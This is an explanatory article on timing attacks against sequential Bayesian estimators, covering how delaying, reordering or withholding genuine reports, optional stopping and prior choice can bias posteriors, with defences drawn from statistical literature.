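# Timing attacks on sequential Bayesian estimators: how the choice of when to supply data can bias a posterior, and how to prevent it

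## How sequential Bayesian estimators work and where timing can bias them

A sequential Bayesian estimator holds a probability distribution over an unknown quantity and revises it each time new data arrive, using each revised distribution as the starting point for the next revision. Radar trackers work this way, as do election forecasts that add polls one at a time and some clinical trials that analyse results while still enrolling patients. A timing attack is an attempt to bias such an estimator by choosing when genuine, unaltered data reach it, in what order, or whether they reach it by a given date. For example, an election forecast can be badly off on the day somebody acts on it even if every poll in it is real and correctly reported.

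No established field studies timing attacks under that name. Statisticians have studied experimenters who stop collecting data when the results suit them, and case counts that arrive late. Economists model people who withhold bad news. Control engineers study measurements sent over unreliable networks, and machine-learning security researchers study corrupted training data. A small group of researchers on logical uncertainty study how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, where the order in which a learner hears true statements matters. These fields make different assumptions but share Bayes' rule, which has two properties that protect an estimator against bad timing, each under conditions that an attacker can try to break.

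### Updating on a coin

Take a coin whose long-run share of heads, θ, is unknown. Somebody tosses it and reports the results to a learner. Before any report the learner has a prior, a distribution that says how plausible each value of θ is. The likelihood is the probability of a report y under each value of θ: for heads it is θ, for tails 1 − θ. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the product so that it sums to one. The result is the posterior:

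p(θ | y) = p(θ) · p(y | θ) / p(y)

Here p(y) is the overall probability that the learner gave to the report before it came.

The arithmetic is simple when the prior is a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) · (1 − θ)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a + b). A report of heads multiplies that density by θ, which raises a by one, and a report of tails raises b by one, so the learner only has to store these two numbers. Beta(1, 1) is flat and favours no value of θ. Five reports of heads turn it into Beta(6, 1), which has a mean of 6/7.

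A learner who wants to choose between hypotheses, not estimate θ, can use the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Posterior odds equal prior odds times the Bayes factor. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) works through a case with two hypotheses that start out equally likely. Under the first, the coin is exactly fair, and under the second, which we can call "unfair", θ could be anything and has a flat prior. Five heads in a row have probability 1/32 if the coin is fair and 1/6 if it is unfair. The Bayes factor for "unfair" is therefore 16/3, and the probability of that hypothesis rises from 1/2 to 16/19, or about 0.84.

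### Why order cannot matter once everything has arrived

After n reports the posterior is the prior times n likelihood terms, rescaled:

p(θ | y₁, …, yₙ) ∝ p(θ) · p(y₁ | θ) · … · p(yₙ | θ)

A product does not depend on the order of its factors, so five heads and five tails update a flat prior to Beta(6, 6) whether the heads come first, last or in alternation.

The posteriors on the way to that endpoint can differ a great deal, though. A chapter of the textbook Bayes Rules!, *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, bases an example on Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which 26 of 40 participants delivered what they took to be a severe electric shock to another person. Suppose that a psychologist expects few people to obey, starts from a Beta(1, 10) prior, and gets the results over three days: 1 of 10, then 17 of 20, then 8 of 10. The posterior moves to Beta(2, 19), Beta(19,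 22) and finally Beta(27, 24). With the days reversed, it moves to Beta(9, 12), Beta(26, 15) and the same Beta(27, 24). The estimated share of people who obey is about 10% after the first day and 46% after the second in the original order, but 43% and 63% in the reverse order. Whoever arranges the days can therefore change the estimate that someone acts on after the second day.

Order invariance in this form requires a static model (θ is the same for every report), exact updating, and that all the data arrive. The reports must also be independent given θ, so that the likelihood splits into separate factors. The proof in Bayes Rules! further assumes that the reports are independent even when θ is unknown, but the result can hold without this. It holds for the coin, even though five heads make a sixth more likely than heads was at the start.

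### Why the average belief stays where it is

Since beliefs along the way do depend on order, an attacker might hope to profit by having somebody read them at a good moment. The second property of Bayes' rule limits that hope. Before a report comes, the learner can list the reports that might come, the probability of each, and the posterior that each would produce. The average of those posteriors, weighted by the probabilities, is the prior:

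Σ p(θ | y) · p(y) = Σ p(θ) · p(y | θ) = p(θ)

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible reports sum to one for any θ. Probabilists call a process with this property a martingale, their term for a fair game.

Metodiev and colleagues check it on the coin that has just come up heads five times. The learner gives a sixth head a probability of about 0.80. A head would raise the probability that the coin is unfair from 16/19 (about 0.84) to 0.90, and a tail would lower it to 0.60. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel exactly, so the average is still 16/19. The same holds if the learner looks ahead a hundred tosses.

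Timing can change the spread of the learner's possible posteriors without changing their average, which matters when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose an official will withdraw the coin once the probability that it is unfair passes 0.9. If the official reads the posterior after five heads, withdrawal is impossible. If a sixth report arrives first, withdrawal has an 80% chance by the learner's own probabilities, though the average belief is the same. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) makes the general point with a prosecutor and a perfectly rational judge. Bayes' rule fixes the expected value of the judge's beliefs but constrains nothing else about them, so a prosecutor can raise the chance of a conviction by choosing well what evidence to gather and present.

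This average is taken over the learner's own predictions, but the coin is either fair or not, and the attacker may know which. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) takes the average under the true state instead. In its example, Alice assigns a probability of 0.1 to her die being loaded so that a five comes up one time in five. The die is in fact loaded. Four times in five, a throw shows another number and her belief that the die is loaded falls to 0.0964. Otherwise it shows a five and her belief rises to 2/17, about 0.118. Her average belief after one throw is therefore 0.10064, slightly above her prior. Francetich and Kreps prove that, averaged under the true state, belief in that state never falls below the prior. The signals may depend on each other and differ in kind from one date to the next, so "no report came today" can count as a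 signal. The theorem requires the learner's likelihoods to be accurate, which for a signal like that means knowing how the reporting works.

Most timing attacks exploit that requirement. Consider a single coin toss and a flat prior, so the learner's estimate of θ starts at 1/2. The reporter passes on heads at once but holds tails back until after the reading time, when somebody reads the posterior and acts on it. A learner who knows this treats silence as tails, so its estimate moves to 1/3 on silence and 2/3 on heads. The average is 1/2, as it should be. A naive learner updates as if arrival times carried no information about the data or the unknown quantity. It also moves to 2/3 on heads, but it stays at 1/2 on silence, so its average estimate is 7/12 even though the reporter has told it nothing false.

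The same 7/12 results if the reporter is prompt but someone who has already seen the toss chooses the reading time, waiting for a head to reach the learner and reading before a tail does, because for this learner delaying a report is equivalent to reading early.

When may a learner safely ignore the reason why the reports stopped? Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, give the answer for a test of two hypotheses, H₁ against H₀. The correct odds, given both the data and the fact that collection stopped there, are the ordinary posterior odds multiplied by

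P(stop | data, H₁) / P(stop | data, H₀)

If the stopping rule depends only on data that the learner also has, those data determine whether collection stops, so both probabilities are 1 and the factor disappears. A rule with a random element or a hidden setting is also harmless, provided that the hidden part is independent of which hypothesis is true. A reporter who stops because of tosses that the learner has not received violates this condition, and a naive learner then wrongly omits the factor.

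A stopping time is a moment that an agent can recognise when it arrives, using only what it knows by then. In *Stopping to reflect*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016) pose a closely related problem in philosophical terms, about an agent whose "later" is not a stopping time. When that moment comes, the agent is unsure whether it has come. The naive coin learner is in the same position, because it does not know that someone is taking a reading when its estimate is at 1/2.

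### The five-part checklist

Between them, the conditions behind the two protections yield five questions to ask about any estimator. Timing can bias it if:

1. Another party picks the reading time. If that party knows no more than the learner does, its choice widens the spread of beliefs, within a limit that probability theory supplies. If it knows more, it can shift the average as well.
2. The delay of a report depends on what the report says, or on the unknown quantity itself. Whatever has arrived by the reading time is then a slanted sample.
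3. The estimator weights data by time. Estimators of changing quantities often multiply old evidence at every step by a number below one, a forgetting factor, so the reports that arrive last count for most.
4. The estimator's approximations depend on order.
5. The learner cannot work out all the logical consequences of what it believes.

Timing attacks pose little risk to an estimator that meets all five criteria. Late reports leave its estimate less certain until they arrive, but they do not bias it.

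Order dependence caused by approximation is easy to miss because the textbook theorem seems to rule it out. Ian Evans noticed it when he ran BEHR, a program for analysing astronomical data, on several datasets in turn, using each posterior as the next prior. The answer seemed to depend on the order of the datasets. According to *ab posteriori ad priori*, a note on a Harvard astrophysics site, this happened because BEHR approximated each posterior before passing it on, and its developers have since corrected the problem. The order dependence in this case was accidental, but someone could deliberately look for an order that changes the result.

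Human judgement is an even rougher approximation, and in many organisations a person interprets the data before a decision is made. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, had participants guess which of two states held from four signals that arrived one at a time, and varied the position of a signal that contradicted the other three. Order had almost no effect on most participants, but it had a large effect on between a quarter and a third of them. Their belief in the state that the evidence favoured was 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the contrary signal came last, and many ended up backing the wrong state.

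Updating the coin's two counts assumes that the latest posterior fully summarizes the evidence so far. Sarnoff also tested this assumption, and it failed for these participants. They reported more extreme beliefs when they had built up a prior themselves, signal by signal, than when the experimenter gave them the same number, and the gap reached 15 points in some conditions. So a participant who passes the order test can still be sensitive to how the evidence was divided up. The result comes from a working paper on a laboratory task with balls and urns, but it gives some reason to test a human step in an estimator separately from the software.

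Bayes' rule in its standard form assumes that a learner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. This assumption is harmless when estimating a coin's bias, but it fails for a learner that assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, because that learner is still trying to find out what follows from its beliefs. Each new proof is then new data, and someone has to decide which proofs the learner receives first.

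### Describing the adversary

Calling an estimator vulnerable means little unless we specify the adversary's powers, knowledge, budget and goal.

An adversary can exploit timing by delaying a report, reordering several reports, stopping the stream, withholding a report permanently, or re-stamping a report, which means attaching a false date to a genuine measurement. A given adversary may have only some of these powers, and a given estimator may be immune to some. Swapping two reports has no effect on the exact coin learner once it has both, but it changes the answer of an estimator with a forgetting factor. Re-stamping harms only an estimator that uses the timestamps.

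An adversary may know how the estimator works, what data it has, and what data are coming. The threat also depends on when the adversary must commit to a strategy. An oblivious adversary fixes its strategy before seeing the sample or the learner's state, while an adaptive adversary chooses each move after seeing them. A press office is oblivious if it must schedule next month's releases today, before anyone knows what they will contain. It is adaptive, and much harder to defend against, if it checks the forecast each morning before deciding what to publish.

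The timing budget limits how many reports the adversary can delay, reorder or withhold, how often, and for how long. Without a limit, the adversary could withhold every report forever and leave the learner at its prior, so there would be nothing to analyse. The adversary's goal might be to shift the average estimate, to get the estimate over a threshold at one reading time, or to move the whole posterior towards a chosen distribution.

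Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, specify an adversary about as fully as one could ask. Theirs is a white-box attacker, which means that it knows both the learner's model and the data. The learner does not suspect that an attacker exists. The attacker gives each true observation xᵢ a whole-number weight wᵢ, and the learner ends up with

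p_w(θ | x) ∝ p(θ) · p(x₁ | θ)^w₁ · … · p(xₙ | θ)^wₙ

A weight of 1 leaves the observation unchanged, 0 deletes it, and 2 or more duplicates it. The total change in the weights can be at most B, and no single observation can appear more than L times. The goal is to bring the posterior as close as possible to a target distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

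Only the deletions amount to a timing attack, because deleting an observation has the same effect on the posterior as withholding it until after the posterior is read. Copying an observation makes the learner count one event twice, which no choice of timing can do. When L is 1, copying is impossible and the adversary can only withhold data. A forgetting factor also weights observations, by raising old likelihood terms to powers between 0 and 1, so an adversary who can reorder reports can choose which ones get the small powers.

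Carreau and colleagues report that relatively little effort was enough to alter the learner's beliefs substantially. Their result is a warning about Bayesian inference in general, but it does not measure the effect of timing alone, because the attacker could copy data as well as delete it and saw the complete dataset before choosing. Someone who interferes with a live stream has to decide what to do with each report before seeing later ones. Carreau and colleagues also remark that reviews of adversarial machine learning notably under-represent Bayesian methods, which is partly why evidence on timing has to come from so many other sources.

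Tampering, which changes what the reports say, is a separate class of attack. *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (2021) describes an attacker with complete knowledge of a forecasting model and a limited budget, who alters its input data, for instance by generating fake connections to a website whose traffic the model forecasts. In timed tampering, the attacker also chooses when to tamper, say by saving all of the fake traffic for the hour before a decision. Timed tampering can do at least as much damage as tampering at fixed moments, and studies of it often appear alongside studies of delay, so it is easy to attribute harm to timing when the false values caused it.

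Re-stamping is a borderline case, but it counts here as a timing attack because the measurement is genuine and only the date is false. The distinction also matters in practice. If every sensor cryptographically signs its readings, changing a value or a signed date invalidates the signature, but delivering a reading three days late does not.

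## Checking who decides when reporting stops

Suppose a company runs a drug trial and sends every patient's result to a regulator, in order and without delay. The company watches the regulator's posterior and ends the trial as soon as the posterior suits it. Statisticians call this optional stopping, which means using the data so far to decide when to stop collecting more. An auditor would find no false or missing results up to the point where the trial ended.

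If the company bases its decision to stop only on results that the regulator also has, the reason for stopping cancels out of the posterior odds, as explained in the previous section. The regulator may still want to know how often the company can get a useless drug approved by choosing when to stop. In 1962 the statistician Leonard Savage claimed that Bayesian learners are safe from foregone conclusions, which are conclusions that an adversary is certain to reach by sampling for long enough. If he was right, a company in this position can never be certain of success.

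### How often a false hypothesis can reach the target

D. F. Kerridge put a number on this claim in 1963, and Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld examined the conditions behind it in *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996). The derivation is short. Let p be the learner's belief in a hypothesis H when the adversary starts, and let q be the higher belief that the adversary wants. The belief reaches q once the Bayes factor for H is at least

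k = q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))

Now list every sequence of reports that brings the belief to q for the first time. Each is at least k times as probable if H is true as it is if H is false, since that is what a Bayes factor of k means. At most one sequence on the list can occur, so their probabilities under H sum to no more than one. Their probabilities when H is false therefore sum to no more than 1/k:

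P(belief ever reaches q | H is false) ≤ p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.95, the Bayes factor has to reach 19, and the adversary succeeds at most one time in 19, or about 5.3%.

In the coin example from the previous section, if the adversary favours "unfair", the quickest way to reach a posterior of 0.95 is eight heads or eight tails in a row, which gives a Bayes factor of 256/9, or about 28. Seven in a row gives only 16. A fair coin starts with a run of eight one time in 128. There are infinitely many slower ways to reach 0.95, but the total probability of ever reaching it with a fair coin is at most 1/19.

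The limit depends heavily on p, the learner's belief when the adversary gains control of the stopping decision, which may be long after the first report. For the same target of 0.95, the limit is 0.6% if p is 0.1 but 47% if p is 0.9, so a learner whom honest data have already brought to 0.9 has little protection against a push to 0.95.

The limit also applies to a company that sees results before the regulator, provided that the regulator receives an unbroken run of results starting with the first. The list already includes every point at which the belief could reach q, so foresight adds no new points. Foresight can bias the average estimate, as it did for the naive coin learner, but it cannot make a false hypothesis reach a high target more often than the formula's limit.

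*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) simulates tossing a fair coin up to 500 times, stopping as soon as the likelihood ratio against fairness reaches 20. Over 10,000 repetitions, 4.2% of runs wrongly rejected fairness, close to the limit of 5% for that threshold. When the ratio was based on maximum likelihood, which uses the value of θ that best fits the tosses so far, 22.5% of runs did.

One toss shows the difference. After a head, the best-fitting θ is 1, so the maximised ratio is 1 divided by 1/2, which is 2. After a tail, the best-fitting θ is 0 and the ratio is again 2. For a fair coin, the maximised ratio therefore averages 2, whereas a true Bayes factor would average 1. Software that fits its alternative hypothesis to the data and then tests it on the same data loses the protection, even if its output looks like a Bayes factor.

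### Why a belief about the sign of an effect is less safe

Many estimators do not test a precise hypothesis like "the coin is fair". They report the probability that an effect is positive. Suppose that a learner estimates a mean μ from reports that each equal μ plus random noise with a variance of 1. If its prior for μ is flat, its belief after n reports is

P(μ > 0 | data) = Φ(Sₙ / √n)

where Sₙ is the total of the reports and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This belief is exactly one minus the one-sided p-value, the probability of a total at least this high if the mean were zero, as Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics*, point out. Repeated looks at p-values are a familiar source of false alarms, and a learner with a flat prior inherits the problem.

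If the true mean is zero, the largest upward excursions of Sₙ/√n grow like √(2 ln ln n), according to the law of the iterated logarithm. That expression has no upper limit, so an adversary who can wait forever will, with probability one, eventually be able to stop reporting when the posterior probability that the mean is positive is above any chosen target below one.

The wait can be very long because √(2 ln ln n) grows slowly. It is about 1.9 after 500 reports and only about 2.3 after a million, and 2.3 corresponds to a belief of 0.99. For any target above 1/2, the average wait is infinite. If it were finite, the average total at stopping would be zero, by a theorem of Abraham Wald's, but this adversary stops only at a positive total. The danger of the attack therefore depends on the timing budget.

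Massonnaud and colleagues simulated what an adversary can do with 500 reports. The true mean is zero, and each trial stops as soon as the belief that the mean is positive exceeds 0.95. The table gives the share of trials that stop and declare a positive effect.

| Equally spaced looks at the data | Near-flat prior (standard deviation 10) | Sceptical prior (standard deviation 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
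| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 8% | 2% |
| 5 | 13% | 2% |
| 10 | 17% | 2% |
| 20 | 21% | 3% |
| 50 | 27% | 3% |
| 100 | 31% | 3% |
| 250 | 36% | 3% |
| 500 | 40% | 4% |

The sceptical prior does so well because it has the same effect as 400 earlier reports averaging zero. To overcome it after ten reports, the adversary would need those ten to average 3.3, more than ten standard errors above the true mean. With the near-flat prior, an average of 0.52 is enough. But the sceptical prior also makes real effects harder to detect. When Massonnaud and colleagues simulated a real effect of 0.11, a single look at the end detected it 80% of the time with the near-flat prior and 61% with the sceptical one.

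The 40% rate is consistent with the 5.3% limit. The limit applies because the near-flat prior is a proper distribution that gives "positive" a starting probability of 0.5, and the target is 0.95. But it limits the average rate over all the non-positive means that the prior allows, and most of these are far below zero, where the adversary has no chance. The simulated mean is exactly zero, a value to which the prior gives no probability, so the rate there doesn't affect the average. Any normal prior, however sceptical, also gives no probability to a mean of exactly zero, and with unlimited reports the adversary is certain to succeed at that mean. If the mean were −0.001, the adversary would succeed almost as often, because 500 reports would hardly be enough to distinguish it from zero.

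The average is reassuring only to someone who shares the learner's prior. Massonnaud and colleagues show this by giving one prior to the investigator who runs the trial and another to a reviewer who judges it. Suppose the investigator's prior is nearly flat and the reviewer expects small effects, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the investigator declares a positive effect after a single look at the data, the reviewer's odds that the effect is positive are 19 to 1. The odds fall to 2.2 to 1 if the investigator looks after every report. The investigator's software gives a probability of at least 0.95 that the effect is positive in both cases, but the reviewer should put it at about 0.69 in the second.

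Massonnaud and colleagues find that repeated looks make a positive verdict less informative even when both parties agree. With a shared standard deviation of 0.25, the odds fall from 332 to 1 at one look to 22 to 1 at 500. They conclude that Bayesian trials suffer from repeated analyses no less than frequentist ones. That conclusion is too strong for an attack on beliefs, because a belief of 0.95 means odds of only 19 to 1. Even after 500 looks, a reviewer who shares the prior and reads "at least 0.95" is right to believe it. The odds fall because trials that stop early have gathered less evidence beyond the threshold.

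### Priors that permit foregone conclusions

A truly flat prior for μ gives every real number the same density, so its total is infinite instead of one, and statisticians call it improper. Such priors are popular because Bayes' rule often turns them into sensible posteriors after a report or two, but the argument for the limit no longer works. The prior puts an infinite amount on both positive and negative means, so there is no p to start from. The sum of probabilities under H also need not stay below one.

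Improper priors cause a further problem in tests. The height of a flat prior is arbitrary. Multiplying it by ten leaves the posterior for μ unchanged, because normalizing cancels the factor, but makes the Bayes factor for "μ is not zero" against "μ is zero" ten times as large. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), an overview of methods for comparing two versions of a product, therefore treats the Bayes factor as undefined under a flat prior and requires a proper prior for any stopping rule based on the Bayes factor.

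Some theorists keep the total probability at one but give up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. Without that rule, a prior can spread its probability evenly over the whole numbers. Each number then has probability zero, although one of them must come up.

Such a prior can lead to a foregone conclusion after a single report. Suppose a machine picks a whole number. Under H, it picks 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Under the alternative, every whole number is equally likely. The learner starts with a belief of 1/2 in each hypothesis. If the machine picks 7, which has probability 1/128 under H and zero under the alternative, the learner becomes certain of H. The same would happen with any other number, so an adversary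 who wants the learner to believe H only needs to let one report through. Kadane and colleagues show that countable additivity rules this out, and that without it a Bayesian can knowingly design an experiment that is sure to raise their own belief in H.

No ordinary software stores a prior of this kind, so the practical danger comes from priors that are proper but extremely wide. These behave almost like a flat prior over any realistic run of reports. In the simulations by Massonnaud and colleagues, the prior with a standard deviation of 10 gave false alarm rates that matched the frequentist rates to the nearest percentage point at every number of looks.

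### The dispute over calibration

In 2014 the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder argued that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians and recommended that experimenters use it. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (2018), de Heide and Grünwald repeated his simulations and then altered them.

Rouder used simulations to test whether posterior odds are calibrated, meaning that they match the relative frequencies with which the hypotheses produce results with those odds. In one example, the null hypothesis is that a mean is zero, and the alternative is that the mean is drawn from a standard normal distribution. He simulated 20,000 experiments of ten reports under each hypothesis and computed the posterior odds for each experiment. Among experiments with odds of about 3.5 to 1 for one hypothesis, that hypothesis had produced about 3.5 times as many as the other. The match was equally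 good at other odds. Rouder then let each experiment run until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or until 25 reports had come in, and the odds were still calibrated.

Hendriksen and colleagues give a short proof. Every data set with a Bayes factor of c is c times as probable under the alternative as under the null. If we add up the probabilities of all such data sets on which the experimenter might stop, the total under the alternative is still c times the total under the null, whatever the stopping rule.

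De Heide and Grünwald accept this result but question how Rouder generated his data. He drew a new true mean from the prior for each simulated experiment, but in a real experiment the true mean has one value, so they fixed it. Their example tests whether a new fertiliser changes the average height of wheat from 1 metre, using a Cauchy prior for the size of the effect, a standard choice in psychology. They set the true average at 1.3 metres under the alternative. With ten reports per experiment, the odds were slightly off. When they stopped at odds of 10 to 1 or at 25 reports, the odds were badly miscalibrated, and in experiments that stopped early the computed odds were on average well above the true ones. Other plausible values of the true mean gave similar results.

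A calculation with Rouder's normal alternative shows where the excess comes from. Starting from equal odds, the posterior odds for the alternative after n reports with an average of x̄ are

exp(n²x̄² / (2(n + 1))) / √(n + 1)

After five reports, these odds reach 10 if the average is 1.24 or −1.24. Suppose the true mean can only be 0 or 0.3. The correct odds for 0.3, given an average of 1.24 in either direction, are then only about 2.6. A mean of 0.3 seldom produces such an extreme average, but the learner's odds are higher because its alternative hypothesis also includes much larger means that would. After 25 reports, the computed odds reach 10 at an average of 0.57 or −0.57, and the correct odds are about 12. The learner therefore overstates the odds mainly when reporting stops early, as it will when an impatient adversary succeeds.

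De Heide and Grünwald also tested whether men and women vote differently, with 100 of each in every experiment. Under the null, half of each group votes Democrat, and under the alternative, 45% of the men and 55% of the women do. With a fixed number of voters, the computed odds roughly matched the true ones. Under optional stopping, they no longer matched even roughly.

Rouder argues that critics judge Bayesian statistics by frequentist standards, when the question is whether posterior odds are interpretable as beliefs. De Heide and Grünwald agree with him about people who really hold the beliefs in their prior, but they doubt that many users do, and they test this with a bet. Jeffreys' prior for a coin, a common default, makes it ten times as probable that θ lies within 0.01 of 0 or 1 as that it lies between 0.49 and 0.51. Anyone who believed this should accept a bet that wins 11 cents in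 the first case and loses a dollar in the second. They offered the bet to several Bayesians who use the prior, and most refused. Savage warned that personal probabilities are often vague, so even his followers have reason to check what happens if the prior is a little wrong.

The test at fixed values is more relevant to defending an estimator, because an adversary does not face problems drawn at random from the learner's prior. It may know roughly what the true value is, and it can choose to attack only when that value makes stopping advantageous.

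### Which default priors survive

De Heide and Grünwald sort default priors into four types according to how they behave under optional stopping.

| Type | Nature of the prior | Example | Effect of optional stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A special prior for a background quantity that both hypotheses share | 1/σ for an unknown standard deviation σ | The odds stay calibrated whatever the true σ is |
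| I | A proper prior that does not depend on the data or the design | The Cauchy prior for the size of an effect | The odds stay calibrated on average over the prior but not at a fixed effect |
| II | A proper prior that depends on the sample size or another part of the design | The g-prior for regression | It is unclear which prior applies after an early stop |
| III | A prior that changes with the stopping rule, or an improper prior outside type 0 | Jeffreys' prior for a coin, if tossing ends after a set number of heads | The prior may cease to be a probability distribution |

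The regression example shows a risk of using a software package's default settings. A researcher applies 20 doses of fertiliser to 20 pots, then adds three pots, then another 11. The g-prior for the effect of fertiliser depends on the doses, so it becomes wider with each addition. If the researcher planned for 40 pots but stops at 23, the prior could be the one for 40 or the one for 23, and the two give different answers. An adversary who controls when the data end can therefore influence the learner's prior as well as its evidence. The theorems about calibration and false alarms do not cover this situation, because they assume a fixed prior.

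The improper prior 1/σ is an exception to the earlier warning about improper priors. Both hypotheses use it for the same unknown σ, so its arbitrary height cancels out of the Bayes factor. It also fits the model's symmetry, in that changing the units from metres to centimetres multiplies every report and σ by 100 but leaves the Bayes factor unchanged. Priors that fit a model's symmetry in this way are called right Haar priors. Hendriksen and colleagues prove that, with such a prior and under some technical conditions, calibration and the limit on false alarms both hold for every value of σ.

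The limit is weaker for a null hypothesis that covers many possibilities, such as "the mean is zero and the standard deviation is unknown" or "men and women vote alike". In general, the limit then holds only on average over the learner's prior within the null, so an adversary may do better at some values and worse at others. In the wheat test, the right Haar prior makes the limit hold at every value of the standard deviation. There is no such prior for the shared voting rate, because that model lacks the necessary symmetry. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, similarly concludes that error control survives optional stopping for precise nulls with priors that ignore the sample size, and for some broader nulls with special priors, but can fail elsewhere.

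Calibration at every σ also requires a stopping rule that a change of units does not affect, such as "stop when the Bayes factor reaches 20". The sum of the squared reports depends on the units, so "stop when the sum of the squared reports reaches 20" fails this requirement. An adversary can still use that rule, and the odds may then be miscalibrated at the true σ. But the adversary cannot exceed the limit on false alarms, because that limit applies to the chance that the Bayes factor ever crosses the threshold, whatever the stopping rule.

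### Checks to run on a prior

A defender can first check that the prior for the quantity of interest integrates to one. If it does not, the limit does not apply and a Bayes factor has no definite value. A flat prior is acceptable for a background quantity only if both hypotheses share that quantity and the prior fits the model's symmetry.

The next step is to compare the software's prior for a study that ends as planned with its prior for one that ends early. If they differ, whoever stops the reports can also alter the prior. The defender should then translate the prior into a few bets about future data and check whether the people who rely on the estimator would take them. The Cauchy prior in the wheat test does poorly on this check because, if the standard deviation is one metre, it gives a probability of more than one in twenty that a new fertiliser adds 6 metres or more to a crop that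 normally grows to 2 metres.

A prior can pass these checks and still be weak at particular true values, so the most informative check is a simulation. The defender fixes the true value, generates reports from it, and lets a simulated adversary stop as soon as the belief reaches the target. The simulated adversary should be allowed as many looks and reports as a real one could have. The defender repeats this for several plausible values, especially those just on the wrong side of the decision threshold. The 40% in the table is the result of this check at one such value. If somebody other than the estimator's owner will act on the belief, the defender should also check the odds under that person's prior.

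If the adversary succeeds too often, the defender can require a higher posterior probability before acting. *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (2026) redesigns HYPRESS, a trial of hydrocortisone for preventing septic shock, with uniform priors and 356 patients. To keep the false alarm rate at 2.5% across all the planned looks at the data, the posterior probability that the drug works must exceed 0.9890 at the look that stops the trial. With a single look, a threshold of about 0.975 would be enough. The higher threshold is set for that schedule of looks, so an adversary who can add looks or extend the trial can still push the false alarm rate above 2.5%.

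*Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* explains that a test that acts only when the Bayes factor against a precise null reaches 1/α keeps the false alarm rate below α, no matter how many times the data are checked. Anytime-valid intervals extend this kind of guarantee to estimates. However, at a sample size fixed in advance, the Bayes factor test can have no more power to detect real effects than the best test designed for that size, and *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that in practice it has less.

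This protection is also weaker against an adversary who may want to hide a real effect by stopping when the data happen to favour the null, because the limit on that error is only an average over the effects that the prior allows. With Rouder's normal alternative and equal starting odds, the average chance of reaching a belief in the null of at least 0.95 is at most 5.3%. But if the true mean is 0.05, the belief is that high after 1,000 reports about 28% of the time, even if nobody has chosen when to stop. An adversary who can choose among many stopping times will succeed more often than that, so the simulation should include small real effects whenever somebody would gain from hiding one.

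## Correcting for reports delayed because of what they say

The limit on optional stopping protects a regulator who receives every result up to the end of the trial, but not a learner whose reports arrive with gaps, because whoever controls the gaps can choose which results are missing.

Suppose a laboratory tests 20 parts from a factory, and ten pass and ten fail. A buyer with a flat prior wants to know θ, the share of the factory's parts that pass. The laboratory reports all the passes and five of the failures promptly, but the other five failures arrive after the reading time, when the buyer decides whether to order. The buyer then holds Beta(11, 6), with mean 11/17, or 0.647. With all 20 results it would hold Beta(11, 11), with mean 0.5. It assigns probability 0.895 to more than half of the parts passing, when it should assign 0.5.

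The delay here is value-dependent, meaning that its length depends on the report's content. The late failure reports will correct the estimate when they arrive, but by then the buyer has placed the order. Late reports are missing when the buyer reads the estimate, so the statistical theory of missing data applies.

### Adding the silent tests to the likelihood

The buyer is a naive learner, so its likelihood leaves out the tests it has not heard about. The full likelihood includes them, along with a reporting term that describes how long each kind of result takes. Let f(t | y) be the probability that a result y arrives after exactly t days, and S(t | y) the probability that it is still outstanding after t days. A report that arrived after t days contributes

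p(y | θ) · f(t | y)

and a test that is still silent after t days contributes

θ · S(t | pass) + (1 − θ) · S(t | fail)

If the buyer knows how long each kind of result takes, f(t | y) does not depend on θ, so for any report that has arrived it is a constant that cancels when the posterior is normalized. The correction comes only from the tests that have not yet reported. If passes and failures have the same distribution of delays, the two values of S are equal, the term for the unreported tests does not depend on θ either, and the naive posterior is correct.

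In the example no pass is ever late, so S(t | pass) is zero and the silent term is proportional to 1 − θ. Each silent test therefore counts as one failure, so the five silent tests change Beta(11, 6) to Beta(11, 11).

### When the reporting term can be dropped

The general version needs a little more notation. Let R be the record of which reports have arrived, and let ψ stand for whatever governs the reporting, such as the laboratory's staffing or its motives. The probability of everything the learner has seen is

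p(seen, R | θ, ψ) = Σ p(seen, missing | θ) · P(R | seen, missing, ψ)

where the sum runs over all the values that the missing reports might have. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gave two conditions under which a Bayesian can leave out the last factor, and reporting that meets both is ignorable.

One condition is that the data are missing at random, meaning that the record R has the same probability whatever the missing values are. The name is misleading, since the laboratory may follow a strict rule. For example, the laboratory might double-check the next part every time a failure reaches the buyer, and report that part a week late whatever the result. Lateness then depends only on results that the buyer already has. The rule for optional stopping is the same condition applied to the end of a stream.

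The other condition is that ψ is distinct from θ, so that learning about one would not change the learner's beliefs about the other. A laboratory that slows down when it has many failures breaks this condition. All of its reports are slow, whatever their results, but the overall slowness is evidence that θ is low. Rubin describes the two conditions as the weakest general ones under which ignoring the reporting process always leads to correct inferences.

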